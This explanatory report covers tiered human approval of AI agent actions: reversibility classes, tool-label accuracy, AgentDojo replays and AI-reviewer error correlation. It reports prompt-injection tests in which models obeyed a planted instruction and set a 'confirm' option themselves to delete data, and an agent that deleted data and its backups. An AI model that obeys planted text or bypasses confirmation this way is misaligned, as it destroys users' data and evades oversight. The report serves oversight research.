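R1, R2 and R4 correspond to reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 covers the cases between R2 and R4, along with every change to access rights, passwords, physical objects or service availability. Waghmare and Sufi admit that this combines two criteria: how hard recovery is and what kind of thing the action affects.

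Changing a database row is in R4 because the tool makes each change permanent at once and keeps no copy of the old value, so the agent can't restore it unless someone recorded it. Clearing the staging area is in R3 even though the loss is usually a few minutes' work. The classes deliberately leave out severity, so an organization that uses them alone will sometimes request approval for trivial actions.

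An action belongs in R1 only if it meets the preprint's conditions for exact restoration: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Suppose an agent enters the wrong price in an online shop. A log of old prices meets the first condition. If the agent is allowed to lower prices but only a manager can raise them, entering a price that is too low fails the second. If a customer has already bought the item, the change fails the third, even if the agent corrects the price a minute later.

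In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) call the third problem "phantom compensation". For example, a company withdraws an offer after the supplier has already acted on it. Withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse what the supplier did, so the company can protect itself only by controlling when outsiders see the offer. Compensation also fails if the agent doesn't know whether the original action happened. When a payment request gets no reply, an agent that sends a refund to be safe may refund a payment that never went through.

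### Unknown tools and saved copies

A tool gets the class of the worst effect it can have, and rules can lower the class for particular uses, such as previewing a file edit, which changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi advise that a rule should describe a narrow, safe use rather than look for the absence of dangerous words. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

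The program assigns R4 to any tool missing from the registry, unless the user trusts the developer's description of the tool's effects. The earlier arithmetic supports this default, since even a 2% chance of a very large loss can justify a review, and few people could be 98% sure that a tool they have never seen won't cause one. The drawback is that a new server with thirty harmless tools produces needless approval requests until someone labels the tools.

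An organization can lower a tool from a higher class to R1 by saving a copy before each use. It has to declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. If the program can't confirm that the copy exists before the call runs, it applies the original class. In tests where the backup storage was unavailable, the test software withheld every edit. A saved copy of a private file covers only that file, so it can't lower the class of a payment, a disclosure or an automatic process that the edit sets off.

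The program doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete. If a backup system reported success without saving anything, an irreversible action would run without approval. An organization that relies on this rule should regularly restore a copy to check that it works.

### How reliable the labels are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to draft and check labels for 536 tools from 20 servers. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, chose a class for 148, and left two undecided for lack of evidence.

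| Class in the registry | Tools | Share | Labels the reviewer agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 28 of 34 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 1 of 31 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 5 of 16 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 11 of 33 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 30 of 34 |
| All | 536 | 100% | 75 of 148 |

The 21.5% is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because agents read and edit much more often than they send or delete. The registry also counts a tool as irreversible if any use of it could have effects that can't be undone.

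The reviewer chose a higher class than the registry for 67 tools and a lower one for six. The 51% match rate in the sample understates agreement across the registry, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. If each class's match rate held across the full registry, about 74% of all labels would match.

The result for R1 is more worrying because R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something without asking, and the reviewer moved 30 of its 31 tools into classes that require approval. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the disagreements partly to different assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change. Their rules also classify a change by how recoverable it is even if it sends someone an automatic notification, which a stricter reviewer would count as a disclosure.

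The review was not independent. Sufi is a coauthor, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. At least one proposal was wrong. The AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it missed an option that writes the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi planned to have three people rate the tools but did not, so nobody yet knows whether two organizations would give the same tool the same label.

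### The hints that tools already carry

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets developers attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it interacts with outside systems. Applications are supposed to rely on these hints only if they trust the server that provides them.

Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that reach outside systems became R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint describes compensation. The two labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. The class based on hints was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

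Many differences between the registry's labels and the developers' hints don't affect approval, since both R3 and R4 require it, but those for 61 tools do. Following the hints would require approval for 41 tools that don't need it under the registry, and would skip it for 20 that do. Ten of those 20 are labeled R4 in the registry but marked read-only by their developers. For each of these ten, either the label or the hint must be wrong, and the preprint doesn't establish which.

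Hints are also often missing. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 servers and found no hints on 58.8% of them. Developers had labeled either all of a server's tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov counted hints on 98,291 tools, 45% of them from a single publisher. Excluding that publisher, 47.2% of tools had no hints. The hint about destruction applies only to tools that aren't read-only, and 12.9% of all tools had one that applied.

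Under MCP's rules, an application should treat a tool without hints as destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that few do. It traces the default behavior in the code of 41 open-source products (25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents). In 32 of the 41, an ordinary tool call runs without any approval step, and in 39, marking a tool as destructive changes nothing.

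Some servers ask for confirmation, but they need the application to pass the question to the user. If the application can't do this, one database server's tool for deleting a whole database runs without confirmation. Other tools require the agent to set an option such as "confirm", which the model can do by itself. Yao and colleagues planted an instruction in text that an agent would read, telling it to delete a note but not mentioning the option. The models set the option and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts.

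Yao and colleagues then paired a weighted sample of 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications. By default, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. If every application requested approval for any tool not marked as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%. But among harmless tools that looked destructive, the share of pairs with an approval request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Needless requests like these wear reviewers out. Labeling the harmless tools would remove them, which is a good reason to maintain a registry. The figures count combinations of tools and applications, not calls, so they don't show how many extra requests a person would see in a day.

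### Replaying recorded runs

To test the classes as an approval rule, Waghmare and Sufi checked which tool calls would have triggered an approval request in 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions are meant to mislead an agent, and from a customer service simulation. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

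They compared their session guard with a simple rule that requests approval for every call that changes something. The guard uses the classes and tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats a later call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. Fetching a web page counts as such a call because an agent can put a secret in the address it requests.

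| Rule | Attack-linked actions that trigger a request | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The guard covers 11 more actions than the simple rule only because of how it treats web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi counted fetching a page as ordinary reading, the guard covered 18 actions, the same as the simple rule. The improvement therefore comes from a rule about leaks, which an organization could add to the simple rule without adopting five classes.

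The guard made nine more approval requests than the simple rule, and both averaged about 1.6 per run. The guard didn't reduce requests because the program requests approval for R2, R3 and R4 alike, so by default the five classes form only two tiers. Only changes in R1 skip approval, and R1 contains 31 of the registry's 203 tools that change something. In the customer service runs, the two rules produced the same number of requests. A budget approved in advance for R2 actions might help, but the replay didn't include one.

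Saving copies barely helped either, removing only one approval request from ordinary work. Of the 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for lowering the class to R1, but 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions.

The replay counts requests but doesn't measure how much harm they would prevent. If people refused dangerous requests at the same 13.6% rate as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop about four of the 29. A refusal might also change what the agent does next, which a recording can't show. Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that their system reduces harm in real use, and they propose live trials to measure this.

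### When undoing an action destroys later work

The recovery experiments tested whether actions labeled as recoverable really were. The file test described earlier compared three ways of removing an agent's edit, with and without a later edit by another writer.

| Later edit | Restore the saved file | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Compare and merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
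| None | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| In another paragraph | Erases the later edit too | Leaves both edits for a person to sort out | Removes only the agent's edit |
| On the same line | Erases the later edit too | Leaves both edits for a person to sort out | Leaves both edits for a person to sort out |

The same thing happened in a database. An agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so the recovery would have passed a test that only compared the two states. A recovery test also has to check that later work survives.

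Git's usual undo command removed the wrong commit when a colleague had committed after the agent. The command goes back one commit, so it took the colleague's commit out of the branch's history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the mistake.

Another git test contradicted one of the registry's labels. When a programmer is merging two lines of work, git keeps temporary markers that identify the merge until someone commits it. The agent made that commit, and the researchers undid it with the documented command. This restored the files and history but not the markers, so committing the files again would record an ordinary change with no link to the second line of work. The registry labels commits R1, which is right for ordinary commits but overstates how easily this one can be undone.

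The browser tests involved closing a tab that contained an unsent draft. The researchers then used each browser's feature for reopening closed tabs.

| Where the draft was | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box on a page that saved nothing | Whole draft returned | Nothing returned |
| Editor for formatted text on a page that saved nothing | Nothing returned | Nothing returned |
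| Plain text box on a page that saved every change | Whole draft returned | Whole draft returned |

The "Close tab" tool has one label, R3, but whether the draft could be recovered depended on the page and the browser. The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the difference in its results may not come from the browser alone. The website's design had the clearest effect. If a page saves every change, people can recover the draft by any of the routes tested in all three browsers, provided they use the same browser profile.

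The researchers chose these examples to test particular labels, not to estimate how often recovery fails. In every test, the other writer finished before the recovery began. No test covered an edit made between the check for later changes and the restoration, which could happen in a busy shared file.

### Other ways to use reversibility

Zhai and colleagues instead classify actions to determine how far back an agent must go when users change their minds while it is working. They add a class for actions that change nothing, which they call idempotent. That word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect. Deleting a file is idempotent in the usual sense but not harmless, so a developer who borrowed the label could let deletions through.

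Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the burden of reversing a compensable action, or satisfy a new request that conflicts with an irreversible action. This follows almost directly from their definitions, but it means developers can ease these limits only by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation option. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, an agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting action discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.4 for one that started over, and the quality of the results was about the same.

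Their example of an exact reversal is deleting a file that the agent created. But the database test shows that this reversal is exact only if nobody has added anything to the file since.

*POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible a tool call is when the agent makes it, by looking for actions that would undo it. An exact inverse keeps its full weight, and a compensating action loses a fraction for whatever it can't recover. For example, if the full weight is 1 and a cancellation loses a fifth of the value, the score is 0.8. Actions with outside effects score zero. A reversal with a condition, such as a refund deadline, counts only if the condition still holds. Unlike a fixed label, the score can therefore reflect a deadline that has passed, but its accuracy depends on the list of reversing actions.

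*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system that takes a snapshot before it overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, and the user can restore the snapshot with a command. By default, the system keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days. The agent can't alter them, which would have mattered at PocketOS, where one request deleted the data and its backups. This protection works without anyone labeling tools or approving requests.

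Fokou goes too far in claiming that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible. If an agent overwrites 300 files in an afternoon, a limit of 100 snapshots would leave the first 200 without a copy. Restoring a whole snapshot would also erase a colleague's later edits, and Fokou describes no check for them. His evaluation measured how many attacks the system blocked and how quickly, not whether it could restore files. Snapshots don't cover sent emails or requests to other companies' services, and he recommends that a person approve these.

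## Approving a whole AI-generated plan

Labels on tools classify single actions, but an agent with a large task often writes a plan first, and a person may approve all the steps at once. This saves reviewers time, and Claude Code's users seem to read plans more closely than permission prompts. But the approval can cover a step that the person would have refused if asked about it alone.

### Tiering a ten-step plan

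The online clothes shop wants to move its customer database to a new hosting provider and asks an agent to plan the move. The shop has signed a contract that lets the new provider hold its customers' data. Without the contract, copying the data there would be a disclosure that nobody could undo.

| Step | What the agent plans to do | Way back, taking the step alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read some customer records to learn their format | None needed |
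| 2 | Create an empty database at the new provider | Delete it |
| 3 | Copy all the records into it | Delete the copy |
| 4 | Ask the new provider's support desk about records that failed to copy | None, once the message has gone |
| 5 | Connect the website to the new database | Reconnect the old one, without the orders placed since |
| 6 | Connect the warehouse's label program to the new database | Reconnect the old one |
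| 7 | Delete the old database | Restore a backup |
| 8 | Delete the old backups | Make new ones from the old database |
| 9 | Run last month's sales report to test the new database | None needed |
| 10 | Close the account with the old provider | Open a new one |

Steps 7 and 8 each look recoverable because each could be undone using what the other deletes. After both, the shop has only the new copy, and anything step 3 failed to copy is gone. Labeling each tool by its reversibility would miss this, so someone has to judge each step at the point where the plan reaches it. Step 8 is irreversible at that point because step 7 has already deleted what would be needed to undo it.

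The whole plan belongs in the tier of its least reversible step, because approving the plan authorizes that step and the other nine don't make it easier to undo. Severity still matters, since a message about file formats is irreversible but harmless. The shop should therefore look for the step that could do the most irreparable damage, which is again step 8.

A plan also needs more careful review than a single action. If each step of a ten-step plan has a 2% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the plan has about an 18% chance of containing at least one mistake.

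### Steps that are harmless apart

Steps 1 and 4 can also cause harm together, though each is harmless alone. Reading customer records changes nothing, but an agent that has just read them may paste a few as examples into its question to the support desk, sending customers' names and addresses to strangers. The contract may cover the new provider's database but not emails to its support staff.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that an agent can cause damage through actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. It recommends nested limits, such as an isolated environment with restricted network access and a spending cap. At the shop, the agent could use a form that accepts only error codes and record numbers, so it could not send the private data out, whatever it had read.

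Checking combinations of steps by hand is hard because ten steps contain 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Software can follow the data instead. For example, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard treats sending as more dangerous after an agent has read something. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends a similar method called taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data, such as text from a web page, could move through an agent's work. The shop could use the same method to trace how private data might get out.

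### One approval before the point of no return

The shop can rearrange the plan so that it needs a person's approval only once, late in the process. The sales report in step 9 should run before the website moves, while the old database still has the correct figures to check it against. The website can then send 1% of customers to the new database, and the rest after a few days without trouble. During this time it should save every order in both databases, so that switching back loses no orders.

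In step 7, the agent disconnects the old database and takes a final snapshot instead of deleting the database. Like renaming a column before dropping it, this exposes any forgotten program that still uses the database while the data still exists. The shop waits five weeks, long enough for month-end programs to run, before a person decides whether to delete the old database, the backups and the account.

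By this point the approver can read in the request how the move turned out: the record totals match, no program has tried to reach the old database for five weeks, and the sales report gives the same figures from both databases. Someone approving the plan on the first day would have had only the agent's predictions.

Waiting costs little compared with the risk. Suppose keeping the old database for five weeks costs $600, there is a 2% chance that the move lost something worth $500,000, and five weeks of use would reveal nine in ten such losses. Waiting then cuts the expected loss from $10,000 to $1,000. A $100 review that catches half of the remaining mistakes saves another $500, so the approval is still worthwhile.

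Some plans can't leave every irreversible step until the end. If customers must receive an email on the day of the move, the shop needs one approval before the email and another before the deletion. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* describes a plan as a chain of subtasks whose effects can be compensated for, but no later step makes up for a leaked address or a lost record. Steps that risk either one have to be kept out of the chain and approved by a person before they run.

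### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

Plans change while an agent carries them out. Suppose the shop's manager approved all ten steps on the first day, and the new database then rejects the column of delivery notes because of its format. The agent leaves the column out and continues. The deletion command in step 7 is the same one the manager approved, but together with step 8 it now destroys the only copies of the notes.

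Comparing the old and new text of the plan would therefore miss the change that matters. The agent should have to ask again before making a change that affects what an irreversible step would destroy, send or pay, or that drops a check or saved copy the approver was counting on. Ghanem likewise reserves for people any decision to widen the limits on what a machine may do alone or to switch off a control. The agent needs no new approval to retry a failed copy or create the new database in a different order.

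Tencent, a Chinese technology company, does something like this in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. According to IMDA, a user's approval of file edits lasts for one session, while approval of a shell command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. In IMDA's example, the user approved a command that fetches documentation, and the later version also writes an unexpected file. This check catches a command whose text has changed, but it would not catch the shop's deletion.

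An approval can also become outdated when the plan stays the same. Between Monday's approval and Friday's deletion, another team might connect a new program to the old database. The approval should therefore list the facts it depends on, such as that nothing has connected to the database for five weeks, and software should check them again immediately before the deletion. Asking for approval later reduces the problem, because most changes to the plan will already have been made and the approver can judge the result.

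### How many bad steps get through

The number of bad irreversible steps that run without review depends on how accurately steps are labeled. For illustration, if agents carry out 1,000 steps and 0.8% are irreversible, Anthropic's estimate for tool calls, that makes eight irreversible steps. If 5% of those are wrong, there are 0.4 bad irreversible steps on average. If 10% of the bad ones are mislabeled as reversible, 0.04 run without review and 0.36 reach a reviewer.

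The reviewer might catch 13.6% of the mistakes, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, or 89%, as its classifier did. The middle column gives the results.

| Share of mistakes the reviewer catches | Bad steps that run if labels miss none | If labels miss 10% | If labels miss half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 89% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Mislabeling sets a minimum on how many bad steps get through, because even a perfect reviewer can't stop a step that never reaches review. But better labels achieve almost nothing if the reviewer is weak, so an organization with both problems should fix the reviewing first.

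The 5% and 10% are invented, and Anthropic measured the other figures in different settings. The 10% may be optimistic, given how few of the registry's "restorable" labels Sufi's review confirmed. The last column shows what happens if the labels are wrong most often on the steps that are mistakes, which would happen if the same misunderstanding caused both errors.

If the shop's engineers use snapshots and delays to make six of the eight irreversible steps reversible, only 0.1 bad irreversible steps remain. The weak reviewer then lets through 0.09, almost as few as the 89% reviewer does without the redesign. For a company whose agents carry out 1,000 steps a day, that means one irreversible mistake about every eleven days instead of every three.

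### Agents write faster than people review

The first difficulty in applying tiered approval to AI is the volume of output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. The study compared records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

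| | Early 2025 or before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Reviewers handled the extra pull requests mostly by approving them without comment.

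The share of pull requests that developers merged and the share they later reversed both stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that neither measure counts incidents or faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company was also unusually favorable to AI and did not limit its use, so other firms may see smaller increases.

Data from public projects show a similar pattern. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61% of 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. A second person had formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about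 eight percentage points lower for those with signs of it. That gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. For people operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews, finds no support for the claim that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more pull requests. In the survey, 89% of developers checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which adds work. Only 13% had used AI to decide which pull requests most needed their attention, the use closest to tiered approval.

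These figures are a strong argument against asking people to review everything, but a weaker one against tiered review. At ten minutes each, reviewing 1,000 steps takes 167 hours, while reviewing only the eight irreversible ones takes 80 minutes. A developer can usually reverse a merged pull request, so a company could sensibly review pull requests less if its people spent the saved time on changes they couldn't reverse. The averages don't show whether the people in these studies did so.

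Even eight steps become too many to review if agents do enough work. At 20,000 steps a day, the eight become 160, which take about 27 hours a day to review. The company then has to make more steps reversible or accept less careful review, because any reviewers it hires would also face a queue of mostly correct requests.

### When the plan's author also labels its steps

A change advisory board relies on engineers to describe their own changes honestly, and Amazon relies on its employees to recognize one-way doors. Reviewers who use an agent's labels for its own plan rely on the agent in the same way, but it can produce a confident explanation for any label, and one wrong guess can lead to both a step and its label. PocketOS's agent assumed the volume was part of staging, so it would probably have labeled the deletion harmless.

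IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain why it acted. It also prefers rules that software enforces to instructions that an agent may lose or ignore. By the same reasoning, the label should come from the records of the service that will carry out the action, like the warning that Railway could have sent to Crane's phone.

A simple rule is to let the agent raise a step's tier but never lower it. The agent may have noticed a danger that the provider's records don't show, and if the agent is wrong, the shop loses only a few minutes of someone's time.

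The agent's account can also bias the approver. Ghanem proposes that people form their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation, for the same reason that hospital checks are weaker when the checker already knows the expected answer. For the shop's deletion, the approver could first write down what the old database contains and who uses it, and then see the agent's answer. That is too slow for hundreds of prompts a day, but reasonable for one deletion.

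### Whether a second AI model makes the same mistakes

Since people can't keep up, many organizations will have another AI model review the plan. Two models help only as far as they make different mistakes. Ghanem expresses this as an equation from older work on software reliability. Let *b* be the chance that the author makes a certain mistake on a task, and *t* the chance that the reviewer misses it. Then

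chance that the mistake gets past both = average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard for both the author and the reviewer. For example, neither model might fail on the easy half of the tasks, while on the other half the author errs 10% of the time and the reviewer misses 40% of the errors. The averages are then 5% and 20%, which multiply to 1%, but errors get past the reviewer on 2% of all tasks.

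In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how much AI models' errors overlap. They asked models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted ones. On one set of questions, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across the six leading models in the study, pairs from different companies shared errors about as much as pairs from the same company.

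If two judges each err on 8% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second judge catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, although it is right on 92% of cases overall. By the nuclear handbook's formulas, this is slightly worse than high dependence.

With a 40% catch rate in the earlier calculation, 0.26 bad steps get through, about three times as many as at 89%. This isn't a forecast, because choosing between answers is a different task from approving a deletion. But Anthropic measured the 89% on commands people had planted, and a reviewer may do worse on mistakes by a model much like itself. Ghanem proposes testing for this by comparing how often the reviewer misses the author's errors with how often it misses errors from other sources.

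*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. Models used as judges also overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company.

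Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" at grading work and finds that the two kinds of judge make correlated errors. It covers only two decision models, and some of the shared errors may come from unclear grading rules or disagreement among the human graders.

The best evidence for a second model is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). Agents wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million random test inputs. The versions often failed on the same inputs, but letting groups of three vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. If the shop's manager writes "remove the old data" without mentioning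 invoices that the shop must keep, both models may interpret it as "remove everything".

A weaker reviewer can sometimes catch more mistakes if it is less similar to the model it reviews. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, small open models were wrong about a third of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of leading models. By the same arithmetic, a small model would catch a little over half of a leading model's mistakes. It would also object to about a third of the correct choices, so it is better suited to reviewing a few irreversible steps than a thousand ordinary ones.

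For many steps a plain program is better than either. A script that counts the customers in both databases gives the same result whatever a model predicted. Where such fixed checks exist, Ghanem prefers them to AI reviewers, but notes that they test only what someone has told them to test. The script would have to compare the columns as well as the totals to reveal the missing delivery notes.

### Logs and rehearsals

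Agents are also easier to review than human staff in some ways. The software that runs an agent can record every command and its result, while an engineer fixing a server at midnight may not remember what he typed.

An agent can also rehearse the move by carrying out the whole plan, including the deletions, on copies of the shop's systems with outside connections switched off. If the label program stops working in the copy, the engineers learn about the delivery notes without affecting any customer. An engineer could do the same, but a second or third rehearsal by an agent takes little of anyone's time.

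For the real move, the shop should run the commands recorded in the successful rehearsal rather than ask the agent to do the task again. The agent may choose different commands the second time, and the rehearsal tested only the ones that ran. If a recorded command fails, the software should stop and show a person how the result differs from the rehearsal.

Like a test environment with only one server, a rehearsal can't reveal problems that depend on what the copy leaves out. A copy with real customers' data needs the same protection as the original. Ghanem allows a machine to run attacks by itself on an isolated copy of a system, but requires a person's approval for each attack on a live one. The same division would suit the shop's plan.

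### Official rules

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require at least two competent people to verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognizes faces in a crowd, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and those for listed uses such as this one won't apply until December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

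The EU chose this tier by the type of system, without considering whether each result could be undone. Requiring two checks makes sense because a false match can lead to an arrest, and nobody can fully undo the harm that causes. But the article allows exceptions in law enforcement and border control, where a false match may do the most lasting harm.

The rest of Article 14 is closer to tiered approval. It requires oversight in proportion to a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, and calls for overseers to be aware that people tend to rely too much on AI. It doesn't list actions that need a person's approval.

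Singapore's framework comes closer to such a list. The government launched the first version on January 22, 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026), and IMDA published version 1.5 in May. It is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

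IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments, and for high-stakes decisions and behavior that is unusual for the agent. It suggests that a person reviewing a plan should be able to edit it, and that an approver should write down a reason for the riskiest actions. If the approver is unreachable, the agent should not act.

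One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a software company that sorts its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them.

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with audits of a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to how systems exchange data | The agent, after an engineer approves |
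| 3 | 10% | Changes to live systems, security and permissions | People only |

Dayos calls everything in the first tier fully reversible, which is doubtful for two of its examples. The company can withdraw access it granted by mistake, but the person may already have read the files. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor may empty the account before the next audit. Requests like these belong in the first tier only if the account has no access to anything secret.

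IMDA also advises organizations to audit their approvers. It treats a low refusal rate or very quick answers as possible signs of rubber-stamping, though either could equally mean that the agent is usually right. Ghanem suggests comparing the refusal rate with the agent's measured error rate, and planting known faults to see how many the approver catches. The shop could slip a plan with a missing column into its queue every few months and see whether anyone asks about the delivery notes.
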